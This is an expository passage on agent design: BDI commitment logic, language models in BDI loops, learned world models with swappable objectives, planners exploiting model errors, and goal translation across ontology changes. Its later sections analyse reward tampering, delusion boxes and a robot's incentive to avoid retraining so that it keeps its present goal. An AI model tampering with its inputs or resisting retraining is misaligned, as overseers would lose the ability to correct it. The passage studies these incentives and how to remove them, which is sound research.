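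Adopted goals also have to fit the agent's beliefs. The robot may still want to serve tea in the garden during a storm, but it shouldn't spend effort on a goal it believes it cannot reach. Designers can require the agent to believe that a goal is possible, or merely not to believe that it is impossible. If the robot doesn't know whether there is any milk, the stricter rule requires it to look in the fridge before adopting a goal that depends on it, while the looser rule lets it adopt the goal and check later.

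Beliefs and desires also need different rules of inference. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, describe someone who wants to go to the dentist and believes that this will involve pain. It doesn't follow that she wants pain. But if she believes that she is going to the dentist, she should also believe that she will be in pain. A program that applied the same rule to beliefs and desires would get one of them wrong. This is a reason to distinguish beliefs from desires, though a program could do so with labels in a single store if its inference rules took the labels into account.

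### Rao and Georgeff's logic of commitment

Rao and Michael Georgeff put these ideas into a formal logic in 1991. Its operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND pick out the possible worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and it treats time as branching into several possible futures. Unlike Cohen and Levesque, Rao and Georgeff don't define intention in terms of the other attitudes.

Write E◇p for "p comes true in at least one future" and A◇p for "p comes true in every future". Two of the logic's conditions link the attitudes. An agent that intends something must also have it as a goal, and an agent whose goals include E◇p must believe E◇p. The logic can then describe how stubborn an agent is. A blindly committed agent obeys this rule, where U means "until":

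INTEND(A◇p) → A(INTEND(A◇p) U BEL(p))

In words, an agent that intends to bring about p goes on intending it until it believes p is true. A single-minded agent also stops if it no longer believes that p is possible, so BEL(p) becomes BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇p). For an open-minded agent, which stops if it no longer has the goal, the condition is BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(E◇p). The tea robot would behave as follows:

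| Commitment | The tea is on the desk | There is no way to heat water | The owner cancels the tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drops the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded robot gives up when it has no way to heat water because it can't keep a goal that it believes is impossible. Under the same conditions, the blindly committed robot can keep its intention only by refusing to believe that tea has become impossible, so its commitment interferes with its beliefs even though the two are stored separately. The single-minded robot gives up if it believes tea is impossible, but not if the owner cancels the request. If the owner needs to be able to cancel an errand, the robot needs open-minded commitment. Proving theorems in this logic at every step would be far too slow, so working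 BDI programs approximate it with the cycle described above.

An agent also has to decide how often to reconsider its plan. A bold agent finishes the plan first, while a cautious one reconsiders after every action. Suppose the tea plan has ten steps, and the robot loses 0.2 points for each check and 10 points for missing an important change. If checking always catches such a change in time, the cautious robot loses 2 points per errand. The bold robot loses 10q on average, where q is the chance of such a change during the errand, so it does better when q is below 20%. David Kinny and Georgeff found this trade-off in simulations in 1991. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, and cautious ones did better in fast-changing worlds. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar choice for language models, and recommends long commitments in familiar,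 low-stakes settings and short ones in unfamiliar, high-stakes settings. Committing to a long plan risks failed actions if the model's assumptions are wrong, while planning one step at a time takes more calls to the model.

### Obligations and agent types

The BOID architecture adds obligations as a fourth component alongside beliefs, desires and intentions. As Broersen and colleagues describe it, each component can be a set of conditional rules, such as the belief that if it rains, the streets are wet. A conclusion from one component can trigger a rule in another. When rules in different components conflict, a priority order decides which applies. In a realistic agent, beliefs override everything else, and the order of the other three components determines the agent's type. A social agent puts obligations above desires, while a selfish one does the reverse. A stable agent puts its existing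 intentions above both obligations and desires.

An agent may have an obligation to be at the office, want to go to the beach and believe that it can't do both. A social agent applies the obligation first and concludes that it will go to the office. Its belief rules then add that it won't be at the beach, which blocks the desire. A selfish agent applies the desire first, which blocks the obligation in the same way.

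Now suppose that yesterday the agent formed an intention to go to the beach. If it ranks intentions first, then obligations, then desires, it goes to the beach, even though it is social. If it ranks obligations first, then intentions, then desires, it goes to the office. An engineer can change the agent's choice by swapping intentions and obligations in the order, without editing any individual belief, obligation, intention or desire.

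A strict order can't represent how much each consideration matters. If obligations rank above desires, an obligation to attend a pointless meeting overrides a desire to see a dying friend, however strong. With an objective that scores outcomes in points, the agent can weigh one against the other. Broersen and colleagues also allow partial orders, which leave some components unranked, but the agent then needs another way to settle conflicts between them.

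### What explicit attitudes gain and cost

BDI agents do well on transparency because an engineer can trace the robot's use of the saucepan to one plan and one belief, both of which the program actually used when it chose what to do. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating explanations at several levels of detail, so that developers can debug the agent and users can understand it. Owners also have a good deal of control, since they can add or suspend a goal directly, and cancel it if the commitment rule allows.

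*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) concludes that BDI architectures prioritize interpretability over adapting to new situations. If the owner asks the robot to water the plants and the library has no plan for that, the request fails, even if the robot knows where to find the plants, the tap and the watering can. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) point out that programmers have to anticipate every situation, which makes the agent predictable but limits what it can do.

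The beliefs in such an agent are also only part of a world model. They describe how things are now, but AgentSpeak doesn't explicitly record the preconditions and effects of actions. A robot may therefore have no general knowledge that tilting a full can pours out water, only a plan, stored under the goal of watering plants, that implicitly relies on this fact. The BDI architecture separates facts from goals in its main stores but combines them in the plan library. An engineer can add a planner that reasons from the effects of actions, but someone then has to supply a detailed model of those actions, which takes a lot of work.

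The original architecture also had no way to learn. Agiollo and Omicini survey attempts to add machine learning to each BDI module. Keeping the modules separate helps because an engineer can use a neural network to turn camera images into beliefs without replacing the rules for adopting goals.

### Language models inside the loop

Ciatto and colleagues use a language model to write plans that an agent lacks. The agent sends the model its goal, beliefs, available actions and existing plans, and the model returns new plans for the agent's library. These can introduce new subgoals, but they cannot use actions that the agent doesn't have. In one illustration, an agent on a grid has to reach its home but has no plan for getting there. A good set of generated plans would have the agent stop if it is already home, step towards home if it can see it, and otherwise move in a random free direction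 and try again. Choosing a free direction is a new subgoal, so the agent requests another plan. The restriction limits what the agent can do, but a plan made entirely of permitted actions can still be bad, as when a robot that is allowed to carry and pour water pours it into a toaster.

Lilobot is a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that volunteers can practise for a child helpline. In the version described in *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), a language model sorts each of the volunteer's messages into a known category, such as asking about the child's feelings. BDI rules then update the child's beliefs, for instance by raising its trust in the volunteer, and pick a response for the model to put into natural words. In a test with 12 messages that belonged to 14 categories in total, the model identified all 14 categories, while the median human coder identified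 13 and older software identified 12. In a second experiment, 37 people tried the chatbot with and without the language model. They found the version with the language model more believable and had a more positive attitude towards it, with weaker evidence that it was more engaging.

Both versions had the same BDI core, so the experiment measured what a language model adds to a BDI agent, not what explicit beliefs add to a language model. When the model can't categorise a message, it writes a reply directly and the belief rules aren't applied. An unexpected act of kindness from the trainee might therefore get a warm reply without raising the child's trust.

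ChatBDI (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) lets existing BDI agents converse without changes to their source code. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that models can propose beliefs and draft plans, but that explicit rules should determine which to adopt and when to revise them. The robot in *BT-Agent* (2026) is not a BDI agent, but it has a similar safeguard. A language model selects the next action, and predefined skills determine whether and how that action runs.

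### Whether a field labelled "beliefs" governs behaviour

Many recent agents use the BDI vocabulary without its rules. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates people with agents that have fields for belief, desire and intention, but a language model takes all three as input and produces the action. The effect of editing the belief field therefore depends on the model. By contrast, the condition `works(kettle)` in an AgentSpeak plan determines whether the robot can select that plan.

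A fact in a prompt doesn't replace what the model learned in training, either. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note that older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation that changed their stored facts. A language model can use a new fact from its prompt during the current session, but its weights stay the same. The model may also have beliefs of its own, at least in the sense that attributing beliefs to it helps observers predict its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that describing models this way works well for highly capable ones. A model may therefore act on a belief that differs from the one in its prompt.

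Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested how much such a field matters. They gave language models a "belief box", a list of statements in the prompt with strengths from 1 to 5, and had them debate. In all three models, an agent arguing for a claim was more persuasive if its box contained a strong belief in that claim rather than a weak one. But the same settings affected the models very differently. In debates about professional ethics, each target agent started with a belief of strength 5 and an instruction to be very open-minded. Facing four opponents, agents running on Phi-4 changed their belief 47% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama-3.3 and under 1% for GPT-4o-mini. On factual questions, target agents in all three models changed their belief less often when facing three opponents than when facing one. These models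 are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

The models in that experiment also reported their own new belief strengths after each round, so no outside rule controlled the revision. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds such a rule. It stores an agent's opinions as probabilities outside the language model. The model interprets the messages the agent receives, but only a Bayesian update can change the probabilities, so developers can audit every change of opinion. But the model still receives the opinion as a description in the prompt, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent's statements will match the stored opinion.

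Explicit beliefs can help even without that guarantee. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* found that agents made better decisions when they had access to accurate beliefs, though those beliefs were hand-designed for each benchmark. But *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports that imposing beliefs through the prompt tended to make models' actions less consistent with their beliefs.

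In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) argue that a stored task counts as an intention only if the program records why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. They reviewed 42 recent systems and studies, which a single coder rated provisionally. Some of the systems have explicit BDI states or can backtrack when a plan fails, but none combines all these ways of managing a commitment in a form that other developers could reuse. A robot with "current intention: make tea" in its prompt might therefore stop making tea because the model's next output was about something else, even though no rule had released it from the commitment.

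## Learned world models with a replaceable objective

A BDI robot can water the plants only if somebody has written a plan for doing so or described how watering cans behave. A robot can instead learn a world model from recordings of its camera images and movements, then use that model to plan for whatever objective its owner supplies. This division resembles the one in the separation principle, except that the model is learned from data and may be wrong.

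Most of these robots plan in roughly the same way. An encoder h turns the current camera image o₀ into a list of numbers ŝ₀ that represents the state of the room. A predictor f takes a state and an action and computes the next state:

ŝ₀ = h(o₀), ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

The planner searches for the sequence of actions a = (a₀, a₁, …) that minimises the total cost C of the predicted states:

a* = arg minₐ Σₜ C(ŝₜ)

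The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. The goal appears only in C. If the owner supplies a picture o_g of the finished task, C can be the distance ‖ŝₜ − h(o_g)‖ between the predicted state and the encoded picture.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres along a hallway and the owner wants it at the 4-metre mark, so the cost of each predicted state is its distance from that mark. Rolling forward a metre at a time takes it to 3 and then 4 metres, at a total cost of 1 + 0 = 1. Rolling backward takes it to 1 and then 0 metres, at a total cost of 3 + 4 = 7, so the planner chooses forward. If the owner then spills water at the 4-metre mark and wants the robot to stay away, she can reverse the sign of the cost. Rolling forward now has a total cost of −1 and rolling backward −7, so the planner chooses backward, using the same encoder and predictor.

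### LeCun's architecture

The best-known design of this kind comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. It has six modules, and the cost module has two parts. In a tea robot they would work like this:

- Perception estimates the current state of the flat from the robot's sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss, such as the milk inside the closed fridge, and predicts what will follow from a series of actions. It can make several predictions when the outcome is uncertain.
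- The cost module scores states. Its intrinsic cost is a fixed function with terms for things like a low battery or dangerous heat. Its critic is a trainable function that predicts future intrinsic cost.
- Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them until the predicted cost is low.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

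The critic retrieves an old state from the memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and learns to predict that cost from the state. If the robot rolls onto a thick rug and its motor overheats two minutes later, the critic can learn to predict a high cost for the rug. The planner will then avoid the rug without simulating the next two minutes.

The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum of intrinsic terms IC and critic terms TC:

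C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the robot can concentrate on filling the kettle now and finding the milk later. LeCun wants the intrinsic terms to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But if the configurator sets a term's weight to zero, that term no longer affects what the robot does, even if the term itself cannot be changed.

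The configurator also weakens the separation between goals and facts. It prepares perception to extract whatever matters for the current task, and it may adjust part of the world model. A robot configured to make tea might stop tracking the plants. LeCun suggests that a generic world model could serve many tasks with changes to only a small portion of its parameters. Tasks could then share knowledge, but changing the goal would also change the model's predictions, so the world model would not be fully separate from the goal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the unsolved problems.

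Planning through the world model is slow, so LeCun also gives the actor a policy that chooses an action directly from the current state. The policy learns by imitating the actions that planning found. A robot that has planned how to make tea hundreds of times could then make it almost without planning. However, the goal of making tea is now built into the policy. If the owner switches to coffee, the planner needs only a new cost function, but the policy needs retraining or some instruction from the configurator.

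### What researchers have built since

LeCun proposed a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an encoded version of the next image rather than its pixels, so it doesn't have to predict details such as every reflection. If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the encoder could turn every image into the same numbers, which would be easy to predict but useless. Engineers therefore add a training term that keeps the numbers varied.

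*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested such a model on real robot arms. Its developers first trained an encoder on video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no labels for the task, the reward or whether an attempt had succeeded. They gave the robots goals as images, in two labs that did not appear in the training data. For comparison they used Octo, a policy that also accepts goal images, which they fine-tuned on the full dataset from which those recordings came. The success rates below average ten trials in each lab:

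| Task | Planner with a world model | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The two systems also differed in their earlier training, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of separation alone. For picking and placing, people supplied part of the plan by giving the robot two intermediate images as well as the final one, and the robot switched between them on a fixed schedule. The planner took 16 seconds to choose each action.

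The intermediate images were necessary because an arm often has to move away from its goal before it can reach it. To put a cup on a shelf, it first has to go to the table where the cup is, so the distance to the goal grows over the few steps that a short-range planner considers. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second planner that works over longer periods and sets subgoals for the first. With a single goal image, this system picked and placed objects successfully 70% of the time, while the planner from *V-JEPA 2* never did.

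*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels, but plans only a short way ahead. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) stacks further levels on top of it. Each level has its own representation and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans towards the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the next level down, so the same list of numbers is a prediction at one level and a goal at the next. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation.

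The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs. This helps when the goal is to reach a place, because the distance to the goal no longer depends on the robot's pose when it gets there. Without the subgoals, though, a planner that used a more abstract measure of distance succeeded at most 31% of the time.

These systems implement the world model and planner in LeCun's proposal, but they use distance to a goal image in place of his intrinsic cost and critic. That distance depends on the encoder, so if the encoder encodes images of a full kettle and an empty one identically, the owner can't ask for a full kettle by supplying a picture of one.

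### Changing the goal after training

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared planning in a learned model with five methods that train a policy. Four of those policies learn to reach goal states. The fifth method, HILP, learns a representation in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two states, then trains a policy to move in any direction through it. The researchers built 23 datasets from simulated navigation tasks, none of which recorded rewards. In one environment, a dot had to get from one room to another through a door. These were the success rates after training on three million movements:

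| Method | Good data | No recorded path through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a learned model | 80% | 34% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Four policies for reaching goals | 86% to 96% | 8% to 26% |

With plenty of good data, the planner did worst. It did better than the four goal-reaching policies both when the data covered only movement within each room and when the movements were random. Random movements rarely include a route to a distant place, but they include the result of each small step, which is enough to train a predictor. The planner also succeeded most often when data were scarce, so separation can help even on a single task.

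The researchers changed the goal so that the dot had to avoid a pursuer. They reversed the sign of the planner's cost, as in the hallway example, and reversed the direction given to HILP, without retraining either. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept further from the pursuer. The other four policies couldn't be tested because they accept only a state to reach. The comparison therefore covers only two methods, on a goal closely related to the old one.

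In another test, Sobal and colleagues changed the world instead of the goal. After training on as few as five mazes, the planner could cross new ones. All the other methods failed, although every method had reached 100% on a single fixed maze. However, the planner took about 100 times as long to run as the policies. HILP's perfect score in the door test suggests that an agent can reuse what it has learned without a separate planner, if its representation captures how states connect. All these environments were simple, and Sobal and colleagues say the findings may not carry over to physical robots.

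Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, tested new goals given in words. A simulated robot arm faced four cubes and three printed pictures, and each instruction referred to a cube and a destination. Identifying them took general knowledge of subjects such as animals, food and landmarks. The researchers trained a world model on 1,728 demonstrations without showing it any instructions. Every 20 steps, their planner retrieved 12 recorded motions, predicted the outcome of each and chose the one whose outcome best matched the instruction. A frozen model trained to match videos with text scored each match.

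The researchers also fine-tuned ten policies on the same demonstrations. On the training tasks, the policies succeeded 90% of the time on average and the planner succeeded 92% of the time. On 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions, the policies averaged 22% and the best reached 47%, while the planner succeeded 87% of the time. The policies moved the arm well but chose the wrong cube or destination.

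This is strong evidence that a separate objective can help an agent follow new instructions, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn new skills. Every test task needed one of the 12 motions from training, and the planner received those motions as options, whereas the policies had to produce the movement themselves. The result also depended on how the world model received actions. The predictor in the successful version received each possible action as pictures of the robot's future positions. When Li and colleagues supplied the actions as numbers instead, success on the new tasks dropped to 24%, about the same as the policies' rate, even though the goal was still separate.

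### How planners exploit errors in a model

A planner tends to favour actions whose results its model predicts to be better than they are. The predicted cost of a plan a is C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a), where ε(a) is the amount by which the model underestimates the true cost. The planner can lower C_pred by choosing actions that lower the true cost or actions that raise ε.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the world model from *H-JEPA*, using the simulated maze. The researchers let the planner refine its actions for 90 rounds and ran the plans from 720 starting points to see where the robot ended up. The true error, a measure of distance from the subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten rounds, then stopped improving and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

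The same model was better at comparing plans that it had not helped to create. It picked the best of eight action sequences from the training recordings 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. When all eight came from long searches against the model, the rate was 12%. This makes sense because an error that applies equally to all the plans doesn't change their order, but a search can select the plans with the largest errors.

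Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose plans, using recordings of which actions had led to which states. They used the frozen world model only to choose among these plans. Choosing from 100 proposals gave a true error of 20.2, lower than the search achieved at any stage they tested. The robot could still accept new destinations. But the second network had learned how to reach places, so an owner who wanted the robot to avoid a place would probably need to train another network.

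### Objective mismatch

Engineers train a world model to minimise prediction error, but they judge the agent that uses it by how well it does its task. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch.

Suppose a tea robot's model has room to predict either the pattern of sunlight on the floor, which has a variance of 9, or the water level in the kettle, which has a variance of 1, but not both. Its remaining squared error is 1 if it tracks the sunlight and 9 if it tracks the water. Training for accuracy therefore selects the sunlight, and the robot can't tell whether there is enough water for tea.

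LeCun's answer is to predict an abstract representation that leaves out irrelevant detail. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees that a world model doesn't need to reproduce every pixel, but adds that trying to reconstruct the image is a good way to find out what the representation has lost. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders whose outputs stay varied, as intended, but still omit physical information that planning needs. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues added a training term that aligns the representation with the robot's state. This improved planning on all four of their tasks, compared with a version trained only to predict the next state and infer the action between two states.

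Training without a goal also favours some goals over others. One of the environments in *H-JEPA* contains an object that moves by itself and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels of the model lost track of it because they couldn't predict it far enough ahead. This did no harm when the goal was to move the agent somewhere, but it would if someone asked the agent to follow the object, which in a flat might be the owner's cat.

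### Value equivalence and MuZero

Another response to objective mismatch is to train the model to predict only what affects the agent's reward. The theory behind this is value equivalence. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state. The Bellman update computes the reward r that the agent expects now plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

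A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same Bellman update as the real world for every combination of them, even if its other predictions are wrong.

For example, when the kettle has boiled, the cat is equally likely to be on the sofa or on the floor, but the robot's model always predicts the sofa. If the robot only makes tea, both outcomes might be worth 7 points, so the model gives the correct value of 7. Suppose the owner then asks the robot to feed the cat, and the robot can reach the cat only on the floor. The floor outcome is now worth 10 points and the sofa outcome is worth 0. The correct value is 5, but the model gives 0.

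*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models are acceptable as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. A small model can therefore be good enough for a few purposes, but a model that has to serve every purpose must be fully accurate.

MuZero (2020) is the best-known example of this approach. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, but looked ahead using a learned model instead of the true rules of each game. MuZero encodes the current position, then predicts what follows from each move within that encoding. It is trained to predict the reward, the value of the position and the moves its search favoured, but not what the board or screen will look like next. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, reducing a version of MuZero's training error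 also reduces the model's departure from value equivalence for the policy that collected the data.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far this extends to other policies. They trained 80 agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. For each agent, they compared the rewards its model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were accurate over a few steps of the agent's own policy, but the errors grew over longer periods and as the actions became less likely under that policy. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

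MuZero normally uses a learned policy to decide which moves to search first. Jinke He and colleagues removed that guidance and replaced the learned estimates of value with simulated play inside the model. Search in the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. With the guidance restored, planning gave a limited improvement over the policy alone in two of the tasks. The policy evidently kept the search to actions for which the model was accurate.

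These experiments changed the policy and kept the reward the same, so they don't directly test a new goal. But a new goal usually requires new behaviour, where the model was least accurate. The study also doesn't show that value-equivalent training caused the problem. A model trained mostly on one policy's data might have the same weakness whatever it learned to predict, and He and colleagues leave comparing other kinds of training to future work. The maze planner in *CriticJEPA* had a similar problem even though its model learned without any reward. In both cases, keeping the search close to familiar actions helped.

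### Why training mixes the parts

Training every part of a tea robot on the owner's approval can bias its world model, even if engineers store that model separately. It can also put information about the goal into the encoder and the planner. For example, the encoder gets better at telling milk from cream, because that affects the owner's rating, and worse at recognising plants. The planner learns to look in the kitchen first.

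This mixing also makes the robot more efficient. A world model that divides things into categories useful for tea doesn't need to support every other way of dividing them, and a planner that starts in the kitchen has fewer plans to consider. Such habits can help a lot, as in MuZero, whose search worked far better with a policy to guide it. If the robot will only make tea, its engineers have little reason to model the plants.

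*V-JEPA 2* and *Grounded World Model* train the world model first and freeze it before any goal is given, so the objective can't alter it. The drawback is that the objective also can't guide what the model learns to represent.

The number of tasks determines which approach takes fewer hours. If a general world model takes 100 hours of recordings plus one hour of preparation for each new goal, and a specialised robot takes 20 hours per task, then n tasks take 100 + n hours with the general model and 20n hours with specialised robots. The general model therefore takes fewer hours once there are six or more tasks. In a real comparison, the planner that Sobal and colleagues tested needed less data than the policies even on one task, but it scored lower once data were plentiful and was always slower to run.

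Engineers can also choose something in between and train a model on a limited range of goals. A household robot's model might learn whatever affects cooking, cleaning and watering the plants, but leave out the sunlight on the floor. The owner could then switch the robot among those goals without retraining the model, but couldn't have it move the plants into the sun.

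## How a goal refers to things in the world model

A replaceable objective can score only what the world model represents. Suppose the tea robot's model has a category for kettles, and its objective gives ten points when something in that category holds boiling water. The robot then retrains on recordings from many kitchens. Instead of a kettle category, the new model has one for appliances that plug in and another for vessels that sit on a hob. If the objective looks up "kettle" by name, it finds nothing and every plan scores zero. If it looks up category 12, which used to contain kettles and now contains everything with a plug, a plan to pour boiling water into the toaster scores ten points.

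A goal can stop referring to anything in the world model when the agent's ontology changes, meaning the set of things and categories the model uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Ordinary learning doesn't cause this problem. When the owner moves the kettle to the study, the robot's belief changes, but its goal still refers to the kettle.

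Even a change of notation in the world model can make an objective reward the wrong outcome. One model might represent 90% confidence that the kettle is full as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An objective that uses the first number as the chance of a full kettle would then reward the robot for emptying it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this pair of numbers as an example of how a new model can reverse an agent's behaviour.

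### Goals over observations

One solution is to define the goal over raw observations. The camera produces the same kind of image even when the robot's categories change, so "a steaming mug in the middle of the picture" keeps its meaning until someone replaces the camera. But the robot can also satisfy this goal by taping a photograph of a steaming mug over the lens.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this temptation by giving an agent a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), so the box is the better choice once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). A robot that averages 0.75 by making tea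 would prefer the box once it was more than 80% sure that the box exists, and exploring can bring that probability close to 1.

The robot has less incentive to cover the camera if it also uses the camera to steer, because a covered lens makes it harder to get anywhere. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this disincentive disappears if the objective has its own sensor. Separating the goal's input from the rest of the robot therefore increases the incentive to tamper in this case.

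The designer could instead define the objective over the robot's whole history of actions and observations, so that a robot that had taped over its lens would get no reward. Such an objective exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, but writing it down may be no easier than programming that behaviour directly.

### Goals over states of the learned model

Hibbard's alternative has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model:

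u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states. The agent scores each z and averages the scores, weighted by the probability of each z.

Suppose a mug of tea on the desk is worth 10 points. The robot's world model predicts that making tea will put a mug there with probability 0.9, so that plan has an expected score of 9 points. The model also predicts that taping a photograph of a mug over the camera lens will make the camera show a mug while the desk stays empty. That plan scores 0 because the points depend on what is on the desk, not on the camera image.

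Hibbard's agents also have a reason to keep their sensors working. In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe directly holds each setting for four steps, then resets at random. The agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the current setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three settings out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875 points. If it feeds itself false observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. An agent that had learned a fully predictable world would not have this reason, because it would lose nothing by blinding itself.

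Hibbard argues from two small examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses its own definitions and reaches a similar conclusion, that an agent has an incentive to deceive itself if it maximises its reward signal but not if its utility depends only on the underlying state.

The drawback is that the goal now depends on the ontology. The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so in Hibbard's approach the designer supplies a specification, such as a description or a photograph, for the agent to match against the learned model. In his other example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". A learned model might contain no such variable, or several. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Hibbard thinks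 designers can rely on finding people, buildings and the like in a model of the physical world, but accepts that the method can't work in an arbitrary environment.

The dependence can also give the agent a reason not to learn. A robot that foresees the switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) expects to empty the kettle after retraining, so avoiding retraining serves its present goal. Engineers can remove this incentive by making the robot plan as if it would always use its present model. They can also update the objective whenever they update the model, but this requires a way to translate the goal.

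### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposed such a method for models with a finite number of states. It looks for a function φ that turns each new state n into a probability distribution over the old states o. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities U:

U′(n) = Σₒ φ(o, n) U(o)

To find φ, a program also searches for a second function that translates old states into new ones. Translating a new state into an old one, predicting the effect of an action with the old model, and translating the result back should give roughly the same state as the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should predict the same sensor readings as the originals. The program adjusts both functions to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

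Suppose the old model of a kettle has three states: cold, warm and boiling. Heating moves the kettle up one state and cooling moves it down one. The new model has two states, boiling and not boiling. Cooling a boiling kettle stops it boiling, and heating a kettle that isn't boiling makes it boil half the time. In both models, a steam sensor responds only to boiling water.

The sensor ties the two boiling states together, so "not boiling" has to be a mixture of cold and warm. One round of heating boils a warm kettle but not a cold one. A half-and-half mixture therefore reproduces the new model's one-in-two chance, and a search with de Blanc's criterion settles on this φ:

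| Old state | Share of "not boiling" | Share of "boiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | ½ | 0 |
| Warm | ½ | 0 |
| Boiling | 0 | 1 |

If the old goal gave 0 points for cold water, 4 for warm and 10 for boiling, the new one gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 for "not boiling" and 10 for "boiling", so the robot goes on making tea. But suppose the owner wanted warm water for a baby's bottle, with 10 points for warm and 0 for the other two. The translated goal gives 5 points for "not boiling" and 0 for "boiling". The robot will keep the water off the boil, but it will treat warm and cold water as equally good, because its new model doesn't distinguish them and even a good translation of the goal can't restore the distinction.

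In De Blanc's own test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor has four squares, but it then learns that there are five. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old model with the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. It split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

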